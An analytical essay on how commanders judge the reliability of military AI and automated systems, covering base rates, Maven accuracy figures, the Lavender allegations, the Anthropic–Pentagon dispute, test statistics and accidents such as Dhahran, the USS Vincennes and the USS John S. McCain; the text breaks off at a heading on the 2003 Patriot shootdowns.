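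These calculations assume that the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same everywhere, but distribution shift often makes them worse in a new place too. They can also vary with object size. The University of Maryland's *Researchers Use Deep Learning, VHR Satellite Imagery to Map Artillery Craters* describes a model that searched satellite images of fields in eastern Ukraine. It found about 56 per cent of the craters, and about 43 per cent of its detections were craters. For craters larger than 60 square metres, the figures rose to 89 and 72 per cent. A commander who heard only "89 per cent" would know very little about how well the model finds small craters, or how many of its detections are false.

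### How test results lose their conditions

To do this arithmetic, a commander needs the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and an estimate of how common targets are. These details tend to get lost as test results move up the chain. The drone's testers might write that the software found 90 per cent of tanks by day, in the open, from below 1,500 metres. The programme office shortens this to "90 per cent detection in operational tests", and a staff officer puts "90% accurate" on a slide. Although nobody has lied to the commander, he concludes that nine boxes in ten contain a tank, which the tests did not measure.

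The published figures for Maven have similar problems. Maven began in 2017 with software that looked for objects in drone video, and the team deployed its first version to the Middle East that December. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week after combat trials began, the algorithm was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. But Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, reports that special operators in Somalia found the early software useless and disconnected it, and that more than half of its detections were wrong even after it had begun to help them.

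Both accounts could be accurate. If software detects 80 per cent of real objects and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of the others, most of its alerts will be wrong when fewer than one object in 17 is real. The two accounts may also describe different places or versions. Neither defines accuracy, so a reader cannot tell why they differ.

An AI system's accuracy can fall sharply when the terrain or weather changes. According to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, she reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In 2024 Bloomberg published Pentagon data in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Military Times reports that Maven's figure fell below 30 per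 cent in bad weather or poor visibility. *Maven, a System That Analyzes Satellite Data to Identify Targets* states that the 60 and 84 per cent figures came from tests, that the analysts worked with the XVIII Airborne Corps, and that the training data emphasised deserts.

The US military used Maven heavily in the Iran war of 2026, but no newer accuracy figures for it seem to be public. The software has probably improved since 2024, but the public cannot tell by how much, or whether it improved in the places where commanders now use it. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson argues that the public needs concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable and where commanders have decided not to rely on it.

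Sellers' descriptions rarely fill such gaps. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) collects short descriptions of decision-support products and programmes, most of them American. One is described as giving users "accurate, global forecasts" up to five years ahead, to help them find places at risk of instability. Probasco and colleagues point out that weather forecasters can make reliable predictions only about a week ahead, even though they have far more data and well-understood physical laws. None of the collected descriptions includes an error rate, though a company may well give one to a buyer in private.

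Secrecy also keeps classified test reports from outside researchers, who might have noticed a condition missing from the tests. Kraus notes that Maven has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years. An American commander with the right clearance can still ask for a report, if he knows that it exists and has time to read it.

A commander who has no test figures for his own theatre may use the confidence score on the screen instead, and that score can be badly wrong. In 2021 a US Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described an experimental targeting model that was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions but had a confidence score of 90 per cent. Simpson blamed the training data, according to Military Times.

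Even good test figures go out of date when the software changes. In an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), signed on 9 January, Hegseth ordered officials to make the newest commercial models available to the forces within 30 days of public release. If test reports take longer than that, a commander will be reading figures for a model that his unit no longer uses.

### Accepting a known error rate

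Commanders sometimes knowingly use a system that makes many mistakes, and this can be reasonable. Manson describes an argument she heard from people planning for a war with China. If a force declares part of the sea a war zone and civilian ships have time to leave, nearly everything still there is hostile, so an algorithm that can detect ships but not identify them might be good enough. In a city, an algorithm with the same limitation would endanger large numbers of civilians.

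In the terms of the earlier example, the planners are counting on a very high base rate, which requires that the civilian ships have really left. A fishing boat with a broken engine or no working radio would still be there, and an algorithm that cannot distinguish between ships would target it too.

The best-known allegation about a force on land concerns Lavender, an Israeli targeting system. Probasco and colleagues cite reports that the Israeli military used Lavender and a second system, Gospel, with extensive oversight before October 2023 and then changed its policy. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender marked people as suspected militants whom the military could then attack. The officers said that the army checked a sample, found that Lavender had misidentified about one person in ten, and approved its use. They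 said that staff then often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike.

The Israeli military denied this, saying it did not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous and the military has not published test data, so outsiders cannot determine which account is correct.

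If the officers' account is right, the commanders knew the error rate and accepted it, so they did not strictly misjudge the system's suitability. More training or a better briefing slide would not have changed their minds. But they could still have misjudged how long the rate would hold. An error rate estimated from a sample applies only to the list that was sampled. If staff later add people on weaker evidence, the share of mistakes will probably rise, and nobody will know by how much without another sample.

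Who should decide what rate is acceptable is also disputed. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr thought that in a democracy technical experts should measure a risk, while society decides whether to bear it. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West object that no such agreed limit exists for AI and that its developers have been setting their own.

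They also reject average human performance as the standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. They think that comparing Maven's 60 per cent with the analysts' 84 per cent could not show whether Maven is safe enough, and neither could a later test in which Maven did better. This seems too strict for a commander who must choose between the two now, since he needs to know which makes fewer mistakes. But because AI fails differently, he also has good reason to ask what kinds of mistake each makes.

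### Language models and military rules

Commanders will find it hardest to judge what a tool is suited to when it will attempt almost any task. Probasco and colleagues describe early demonstrations in which language models identified enemy units, analysed intelligence, proposed plans and sent commands to uncrewed vehicles. Some questions that commanders might ask such tools have no reliable answer. A model can calculate where a missile will land because the missile obeys known physical laws, but no amount of data will remove uncertainty about what an enemy commander will do next.

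The wording of an AI system's prediction can hide the fact that it is based on past cases. Probasco and colleagues contrast a screen that displays "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with one that reports how often unrest followed the same warning signs in the past. The second wording reminds the commander that the figure describes other cases, and he can ask how many there were and how closely they resemble his own.

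*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models know the rules that American forces must follow. Three families of language models turned passages from the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics regulations into multiple-choice questions, which people then checked. The final set has 519 questions. The paper lists scores for 20 models, with averages from 81.1 to 95.4 per cent. Six models refused to answer some questions, but none refused more than 1.7 per cent. The models did worse when they had to weigh competing values or apply proportionality, the rule that expected civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

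In one sample question, an attack is likely to cause 15 civilian casualties. The right answer allows the attack only if this harm is not excessive and the force takes feasible precautions. One wrong answer forbids any attack that would harm a civilian, and the other gives civilians no protection at all. Choosing among these answers is much easier than the commander's task of finding out whether the number is 15 or 50 and then deciding whether it is excessive.

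Johns and colleagues conclude that it is premature to use general-purpose language models for military decision support without additional controls. This is sensible, but their scores are only weak evidence for it, because most of the models they tested were small or old and the strongest models of 2026 might do better. Even a perfect score would not show that a model was fit for targeting, because the questions do not test how it handles uncertain sensor data, enemy deception or long plans, as the researchers acknowledge.

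### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A disagreement over suitability became public in early 2026. Anthropic, which had been supplying its Claude models for classified military work, refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Manson, the company's position was that language models were not ready for such weapons and needed more testing. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, likewise writes that Anthropic told the Pentagon Claude was not reliable enough for these weapons. The company did not object to Claude helping with targeting when people made the decisions.

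The Pentagon holds that the law should set the limits on military use of AI and that suppliers should not add their own. Hegseth's strategy calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and orders officials to put "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services within 180 days. Hegseth told senators that people, not AI, make lethal decisions. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that an AI tool's operator and the chain of command are responsible for its lawful use.

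Manson thinks the two sides came close to agreement and the outcome depended partly on the word "appropriate". Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which she reads as allowing people to supervise a weapon without making each decision. After the talks failed, the Pentagon labelled Claude a supply chain risk, and the two sides were in a legal battle when Lyngaas wrote in May. Other companies, including Google, were more willing to accept the Pentagon's terms, according to Kraus.

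Crootof thinks Anthropic's warning is credible because it went against the company's interest. Military contractors usually have no reason to play down what their products can do, because they want to sell them. They are also protected from product liability, so others bear the consequences of defects. This is a fair point, but Anthropic also gains from a reputation for caution, and neither Crootof nor Manson gives an error rate for Claude in such a weapon. The warning would be more useful to a commander if it came with test results.

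The dispute is about both whether Claude is reliable enough and who should decide which weapons to use. Tests could largely answer the first question but not the second, because someone could accept everything Anthropic says about reliability and still think that elected governments, not companies, should decide. Starr's division of labour would give Anthropic a stronger case for reporting the risk than for deciding whether the country should bear it.

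The Pentagon's formula also has a weakness, because "any lawful use" covers far more than validated use. The law of war does not prohibit a commander from asking a language model to do something nobody has tested. He may have a duty to check the model's reliability first, because the user of an autonomous system needs some confidence that it will stay within the law, as the former Pentagon lawyer Gary Corn told Lyngaas. But a contract that permits every lawful use does not help him determine how reliable the model is.

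### Unit certification and the case for speed

*AI for Military Decision-Making*, a 2025 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes that commanders state when, where and in what context a unit may use a decision-support system. Operators who take part in lethal operations would have to pass examinations. Whole units would need regular certification, because a system and its surroundings can change after everyone has been trained. Each unit would also have a responsible AI officer, who would record errors much as safety officers already record mishaps.

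In their 2024 paper, Probasco and colleagues compared these limits to rules of engagement, which commanders already tighten or relax as conditions change. A certificate for the drone unit might cover daylight flights over open desert, with at least 30 seconds for each thermal check. If the unit moved to farmland, the certificate would be invalid until someone had flown over local fields and counted the false boxes. This check would reveal a fall in the base rate, which examining individual operators would not.

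Certification is harder to maintain in a war because people are needed to find out what each strike actually hit. Military Times, citing Politico, reported that Hegseth cut US Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one.

Other remedies focus more directly on commanders. CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* recommends that senior decision-makers take part in testing the systems they will rely on. A general who has seen the software wrongly flag a tractor is less likely to trust a slide that calls it 90 per cent accurate. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision-support software. They would make one named person accountable for each engagement and require operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. At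 5,000 targets a day, operators could do this only if commanders slowed the pace or added staff.

Hegseth's strategy, by contrast, lists testing and certification, when they slow fielding, among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate. It also creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Hegseth has said that the Pentagon now treats such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The strategy's central claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In effect, this sets a department-wide policy on acceptable error without giving a figure for it.

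There is a serious case for fielding AI quickly, because a force that waits for perfect software may lose people whom imperfect software would have saved. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maven's models were not adapted to snow or to tanks. American staff gathered new images and asked companies to retrain the models overnight, Manson says. A two-year test programme would have been too slow to help the Ukrainians. By May the XVIII Airborne Corps was regularly passing them possible targets, and on its busiest day it sent 267.

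But that success depended on people noticing that the models did not suit the theatre and correcting them. The strategy could support this work, since it calls for user feedback within days. It also requires officials to measure how fast they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, and to base future funding mainly on use and effect. The Pentagon's chief AI office has to decide what counts as an effect. If it counts targets struck but not mistakes, a unit whose alerts are right 15 per cent of the time could look as productive as one whose alerts are right 67 per cent of the time.

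## How design flaws pass through testing

A commander who reads the full test report, including the test conditions, can still deploy a faulty system, because the testers may have missed the fault. They may not have tried the conditions that trigger it, run enough trials to see a rare failure, or noticed that their simulator was incomplete. Some faults stay hidden because only experts tried the controls. Others appear only when two systems are connected, or are introduced by an update after testing.

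### Conditions that nobody tried

In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers after a Patriot battery failed to intercept it. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second and stored one tenth as a binary number cut to 24 digits, which made each tick about a ten-millionth of a second too small. After 100 hours of continuous running, the error had grown to about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar searched for the missile in the wrong place.

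Engineers knew about the timing error and had written a patch. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) reports that they did not give it priority because they thought crews were unlikely to run the computer for long without restarting it. An eight-hour test would have produced less than a tenth of the error. Because the software was rule-based, anyone who knew how long crews left it running could have predicted the failure with simple arithmetic.

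No such calculation is possible for a machine-learning model, and a smaller change in conditions can ruin its results. The accuracy of an experimental US Air Force model that General Simpson described in 2021 fell from a supposed 90 per cent to about 25 per cent on new data. Simpson said the model had learned from images of a single missile seen at an oblique angle, and then received images of several missiles from a sensor looking almost straight down.

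Testing the model on twenty labelled images from the second sensor would have exposed a drop in accuracy from 90 to 25 per cent. A model that is 90 per cent accurate will almost never get ten or more of the twenty wrong, while one that is 25 per cent accurate almost always will. These figures are old and don't show how accurate current models are, but the same small test still works whenever a unit changes its sensor, region or season.

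### What a clean test record proves

Rare failures are much harder to find. Suppose that each use of a system has the same probability *p* of failing and that failures are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, testers calculate a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, which is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have a 5 per cent chance of happening. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is about 3/*n* for large *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

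After 300 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent, or 10 failures in 1,000 uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the trials can't show that. Lowering the bound to one failure in 10,000 uses takes 30,000 trials without a failure, and no army will fire that many missiles in testing. If one of the 300 trials fails, the bound rises to about 1.6 per cent.

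All this holds only if use in the field resembles the test. Suppose the drone crew's software passes 300 trials, 270 by day and 30 at dusk. The bound for dusk alone is about 10 per cent. If none of the trials took place over a town, there is no bound for towns. The trials must also differ from one another, because testers learn little more from 300 passes over the same three parked tanks than from three.

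With rule-based software, engineers can sometimes prove from the code that a certain failure cannot occur. They can seldom do this with a large neural network, so they rely more on trials for these newer systems. Developers also change the newer systems more often.

### Simulators, expert users and connected systems

A simulator can run 30,000 trials overnight, but it can reveal only the failures that its builders made possible in it. The US military's research agency, DARPA, developed a dogfighting program that easily beat a human pilot in simulation. The agency then put the program in a real aircraft with an experienced test pilot, who could switch it off and take over. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, the researcher Josh Wallin said that test pilots shut the program down because of the same novel manoeuvres that had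 excited its developers. The developers had apparently not learned from the simulation how a person on board would react.

Field tests can differ from war in a similar way. Ding cites Rebecca Slayton, who has shown that missile defences need very different software settings in field tests and in real use, so even a test with live missiles is partly a test of a different system from the one used in war.

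Tests by expert users miss a different sort of fault. The engineer who designed the drone crew's screen knows that a thin box means low confidence, so he will never mistake it for a firm detection. He could test the screen many times without discovering that a tired corporal would misread the box on the first night. Wallin said that developers should start talking to operators well before operational tests, which is when many programmes first hear from them.

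Some faults arise only when products work together. The drone software might send a tank's coordinates in one map system while the artillery's computer reads them in another, which can shift the location by hundreds of metres. Each product would still pass its own tests. The number of possible pairings also grows quickly, from 45 with ten connected systems to 190 with twenty, not counting groups of three. Wallin thinks that testers can't practically try every combination and that some unexpected behaviour will always remain.

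### Updates after the tests

Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the Pentagon used to upgrade software in blocks every couple of years, which left time for developmental tests, operational tests and a gradual introduction. He expects AI updates to take hours or days.

If a unit can run ten realistic trials a day and receives a new version every week, it gets only 70 trials per version, and the lowest upper bound it can put on the failure rate is about 4 per cent. Results from earlier versions keep some of their value, but retraining a neural network may change any of its answers, including ones that were right before. In conventional software, engineers who change one rule can often trace which functions depend on it and retest those.

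Slowing down updates also carries risks. At Dhahran, the danger came from the old software, and the update would have removed it. Shanahan argued that AI left without updates in wartime will become outdated or be compromised by enemy interference, until it is worse than having no AI. He suggested training people in each unit to test updates. A unit tester could run the twenty-image check in an afternoon, but could not establish that a failure occurs less than once in 10,000 uses.

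### Ding's argument about software acquisition

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, traces many of these faults to how armed forces buy software. The Pentagon has typically used a waterfall model, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the product, and testers and users try it near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that attributed 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions to the concept stage, before anyone had written much code.

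In his account, late consultation causes three problems: users get confusing controls, developers don't learn how units will really run the system (as at Dhahran), and the buyer may field the product even when tests expose a hazard. John Hawley, the Army psychologist, recalled an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. Hawley's user tests had found the problem, but the Army had already spent the money and gave soldiers the interface unchanged.

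Ding sets this explanation against two older ones. Normal accidents theory holds that accidents are inevitable in very complex, tightly coupled systems, so a small fault spreads before anyone can stop it. Researchers studying high reliability organisations have found that some groups, such as the crews of American nuclear submarines, run dangerous technology with very few accidents because of their experience, training and habit of learning from failures. Ding objects that scholars in both traditions start with the system already in service and ignore the contractors who built it. He counts a case as strong evidence for his own theory if the accident resulted from a hazard that people knew about during development, and neither a simpler system nor more training would have removed it.

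Ding's main cases are all accidents. The Pentagon typically bought software through the waterfall model, so most of the software that never contributed to an accident presumably came from the same process. Ding can therefore show how late consultation led to harm in particular cases, but not how much it raises the risk.

### The USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them when it was climbing. The ship's Aegis combat system was rule-based software that tracked aircraft and paired them with weapons. The official investigation, known as the Fogarty report, established that Aegis had the correct altitudes throughout. Investigations attributed the disaster mainly to human error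 under stress and pointed to "scenario fulfilment", in which a trained team ignores evidence that doesn't fit the attack it expects.

Kahn and colleagues, who ran the West Point experiment, treat the case as one in which people rejected a machine's correct identification. But in Ding's account, Aegis supplied correct altitudes, which is not the same as identifying an airliner, and the crew seems to have misread the data rather than disbelieved it.

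The display was easy to misread because it showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether that altitude was rising or falling. Operators had to work that out by comparing readings taken at different times, in their heads or on scratch pads, and only four minutes passed between the airliner's appearance on the radar and the decision to fire. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA in the mid-1970s, told Ding that he had pushed for a rate-of-change indicator and had ended up screaming at his boss about it. Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis, so he knew what operators faced. He also recalled that the Navy reviewed the written requirements and then came back for a single meeting of a few hours.

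Testing was unlikely to reveal the problem. Three weeks after the shootdown, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) reported many limits on the Aegis tests. RCA's test site was on land and could not fire missiles, and the version tested there differed from the one in service. On the ranges, threats came only from a predictable area, and crews could guess that one was coming when other aircraft left. The auditors did their interviews between September 1987 and March 1988, before the accident, so hindsight can't have shaped what they heard.

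A fault between connected systems may have contributed too. Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway later reconstructed how the airliner could have lost its track number. The *Vincennes* had labelled it 4474, and the USS *Sides* had labelled it 4131. Aegis may have merged the two tracks under 4131 without alerting anyone, then reassigned 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. A crew member who asked about 4474 would have been told that the aircraft was descending, which was true of the Navy aircraft. A competing explanation is that someone mistook the airliner's decreasing range for decreasing altitude.

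The two explanations call for different fixes. Jaffe's indicator might have corrected someone who confused range with altitude. But if the crew was looking at the wrong aircraft, the indicator would have shown a descent and made them more confident in their mistake. In that case, they needed a warning that the aircraft's track number had changed.

The case is good but imperfect evidence for Ding's theory. Someone had identified the awkward altitude display as a hazard more than ten years earlier, and the 153-page Fogarty report never mentions RCA. But RCA had a former operator on the project from early on, and his boss overruled him. Hearing from users sooner would not have been enough unless someone was willing to act on what they said. Training also mattered. According to a *Newsweek* investigation that Ding cites, the tactical officer was uncomfortable with computers and stuck paper notes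 on his screen.

### The USS *John S. McCain*

The destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with the oil tanker *Alnic MC* near Singapore on 21 August 2017, killing ten of the destroyer's sailors. The destroyer's steering and engine controls ran on conventional automation with touch screens. About an hour before the collision, the commanding officer had put the system into backup mode, which let crew at different stations take over the steering. The crew lost track of which station controlled each propeller's thrust, and the ship swung suddenly to port into the tanker's path.

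The Navy at first blamed the crew, and it dismissed the ship's top officers. According to Ding, the Navy treated the software as having worked flawlessly in its report on the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a civilian agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that the design of the touch-screen controls "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision".

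The Navy and the NTSB agreed more than this contrast suggests. The NTSB's statement of probable cause began with the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. The board also found that the watchstanders were acutely fatigued. A wider Navy review of recent accidents criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators trained on older equipment. Both bodies accepted that the crew had made mistakes. They differed over whether software has failed when it meets its specification but its design leads trained people into error, as the *McCain*'s did.

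The design flaw changed how the crew used the ship. Operators told the Navy's investigators that they regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident, and that they ignored fault messages because the displays were hard to interpret. The commander had become used to backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards, partly because he could not understand some of the automated functions during sea trials. An investigator who looked only at the last hour would see an officer choosing a riskier setting, and would miss that the confusing design had led him to prefer it.

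Ding's theory fits this case better than it fits the *Vincennes*. The Navy's own human factors specialists, who study how equipment suits its users, already favoured design principles that conflicted with replacing mechanical throttles with touch screens, but the modernisation effort did not consult them. Even a well-rested and fully trained crew would not have been safe, because the technical documents were poor.

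After the collision, the Navy surveyed ship crews and found that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. In August 2019 it announced that the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, would add physical throttles and simplify the touch screens. Ding writes that there is no evidence that the redesign will take account of users, but the survey seems to contradict this. He may mean that sailors should try prototypes as well as answer questions, which would be a fair demand.

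### The Kabul airlift

Ding contrasts this with the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when the United States and its allies flew out more than 120,000 people in 17 days. The US Air Force assigned arrival and departure slots with planning software from Kessel Run, its own software factory. Kessel Run works in short cycles, giving users an early version, collecting their complaints and revising the software. The project it replaced, which Lockheed Martin had won in 2006, still involved little contact with users ten years after officials set the requirements.

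The software had trouble loading during the evacuation airlift because there were far more flights than its designers had planned for. The team made several fixes within 12 hours. Engineers tested each change in a separate copy of the system before installing it, while liaison officers relayed what planners in the air operations centre needed. Brian Beachkofski, who led Kessel Run at the time, said the team could not have fixed the software so quickly if users had first seen it as a finished product.

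Kessel Run's testing missed the flaw, as anyone's might have, but its short cycles allowed a quick repair. That is valuable when a planning tool loads slowly, because planners can wait or work by hand for a few hours. The worst outcome Ding describes is a plane taking off without refuelling support and having to land where the authorities would not accept its passengers. When a missile battery misidentifies an aircraft, however, its operators do not have 12 hours to correct the error.

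The military directed 2,627 flights during the operation. Even if the software caused no mishaps, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about one mishap in 900 flights, and flights planned by one team in one crisis are hardly independent trials. Most of the praise Ding quotes comes from Kessel Run's own staff and the general who used the product. Ding accepts that the evidence for the benefit comes from one mission, and doubts that continuous delivery without detailed requirements suits nuclear command systems.

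### The V-BAT injuries and crashes

Iterative development also depends on honest reports of what went wrong. The honesty of such reports is currently disputed in the case of the V-BAT, a drone that takes off and lands vertically. After a test accident partly severed a US Navy official's fingers, the drone's American maker, Shield AI, changed the landing gear and put warning stickers near the propeller. Reuters' *Drone crashes and severed fingers at a $13bn Silicon Valley military startup* (2026) revealed that, after these changes, a V-BAT propeller caught the hand of a Romanian navy official on 12 May 2026 during a company training exercise on a boat off Texas, severing two of her fingers and fracturing a third.

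Shield AI told Reuters that the accident resulted from "a violation of established safety procedures, not from a product defect", but did not say which procedure. Romania's defence ministry said it was still investigating and it was too early to assign fault. Nothing in the reporting connects either injury with the drone's autonomy software. The repeated injury still raises the question of whether a safer design could have prevented it, because a warning sticker near an exposed propeller does not remove the hazard. Even if somebody broke a rule, a guard or an automatic stop might have saved her hand.

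Two people with knowledge of Shield AI told Reuters that more than 50 of the roughly 200 upgraded V-BAT drones in the company's internal fleet had been destroyed in crashes during testing or training over 18 months. Shield AI did not comment on that figure. It said that its customers had had only ten operational mishaps since early 2025, that such mishaps are common for this sort of drone, and that the V-BAT had flown 18,000 hours since 2019. Heavy losses in testing can mean that testers are pushing a design hard, but they are reassuring only if the company finds the causes and reports them accurately to buyers.

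In a whistleblower complaint filed in May, Jacob Miller, a former product manager, alleged that Shield AI falsified or removed data in mishap reports and told the Greek military that a V-BAT was flying autonomously when a person was piloting it. Shield AI said that his claims lack merit and that it will defend itself in the lawsuit he has also filed. No court has decided the matter. If he is right, buyers were judging the drone by a test record that left out some failures, and any limit on its failure rate that they calculated from that record with the rule of three would be misleading.

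One reported incident does concern software. In July 2025, employees were testing a function meant to let the drone detect and avoid other aircraft. Two people with knowledge of the test said the drone failed to detect a Cessna carrying two employees and the young son of one of them, and that the Cessna had to turn away. Tests are meant to find such failures, but a first trial against a plane with nobody aboard would have found this one without endangering anyone.

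### What the Pentagon and CNAS recommend

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) directly addresses the problem that the Air Force encountered in 2021. It covers machines that act physically on their own, whether they use machine learning or complex written rules. Its list of testing difficulties includes requirements too vague to test, unrealistic data, immature measures of how people and machines work together, and "black box" components whose performance is unknown in any situation that testers have not tried.

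Its main advice is to test repeatedly, from the first models to use in the field, and to carry evidence forward from each stage to the next. Testers should combine live trials with simulation and use the trial results to check the simulations. They should try to make the system fail, use automated searches to find the limits of its abilities, and certify it task by task. The recommended methods also include runtime assurance, in which a separate monitor intervenes when the machine leaves safe limits, and instruments that record how the software reached a decision, which investigators could use after a mishap.

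The guidebook also states that when a machine acts without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from its user to its designers, developers and testers. That point would have been useful after the *McCain* collision, but the guidebook would probably not cover the ship's controls, because it excludes the automation of tasks on systems that people operate. It also excludes decision aids that do not physically act, such as Maven, which recommends targets to people. The guidebook is advisory, so programme offices do not have to follow it.

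*Safe and Effective* (2025), Wallin's report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, focuses more on how the Pentagon buys AI. It recommends placing operators with developers early in a programme, when changes are cheapest, a remedy close to Ding's. It also recommends that contracts require suppliers to disclose which parts of a product use AI techniques that raise new safety concerns, so that testers don't overlook "hidden AI". The Pentagon should also give contractors and testers common, validated simulation tools instead of letting each programme build its own. A shared simulator would be easier to check against reality, but a mistake in it would affect every programme that used it.

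Wallin told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he worries about the Pentagon being slowed down by process, and that software for personnel matters should be tested against different criteria than a weapon. CNAS similarly suggests relaxing some test-safety rules where a crash would destroy an uncrewed machine but hurt nobody.

Practice has changed less than the advice. In December 2025 GAO found that Pentagon policies for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely did not provide for involving testers early. By August 2026 the Pentagon had carried out none of GAO's 13 recommendations, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), which Representative Donald Norcross also signed.

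### The independent test office since 2025

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), in 1983, after scandals over poorly tested weapons that had gone to troops. The military services run most of their own tests. DOT&E checks whether their test plans are adequate and reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, so it can disclose problems that the service buying a weapon might prefer to leave out.

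In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) quotes him as saying that an internal review had found redundant functions that slowed weapons delivery. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

Sources differ on how many staff the office had before the cut. Military Times reported 82 civilians and 12 military staff before the order. A table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists civilian positions that add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The letter from Warren and Norcross, which also cites GAO, gives 126 civilian positions before the cut. The office has therefore recovered to about half its former civilian strength by the table's figure, or a little more than a third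 by the letter's. The recovery has been uneven across teams, with the cyber team at 9 of its former 10 positions and the land warfare team at 5 of 19.

The office oversaw 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year and 173 in 2025. Some of the drop had ordinary causes, such as programmes being cancelled or finishing their tests. But the remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, or programmes in fields they did not know well. For about two months they also had trouble getting test data because the order had stopped a support contract. As of February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a faster purchasing route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff feared that the services could use that route to avoid tests that the law otherwise requires.

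GAO reported a greater risk that weapons will reach troops with "undocumented" shortfalls. It did not identify a weapon in which this had happened, but an auditor would struggle to find a shortfall that nobody had documented. Defending the general policy in November 2025, Hegseth said that the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". But a flaw that a hurried test misses can become an operational risk, because a crew in combat may be the first to encounter it.

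DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* accepts that testing must keep pace with autonomy and AI. The public can no longer open the office's annual reports on its website because access now requires a Pentagon-issued card. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) cites an official who feared that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble a profile of American weaknesses from the reports. That concern is reasonable for new reports but less convincing for the old ones, which go back to 2000. The Project On Government Oversight found that the links were still public as late as 14 May, so any government that wanted the old reports has had years to download them.

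## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the first two weeks of the Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified what its radar was tracking. Software upgrades did not fully solve the problem, and training did not prepare crews for it.

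A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a van from which two people run engagements. It reports to a battalion, which has its own control centre. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In 2003, Patriot classified tracks using rules written by engineers rather than machine learning.

### The Tornado

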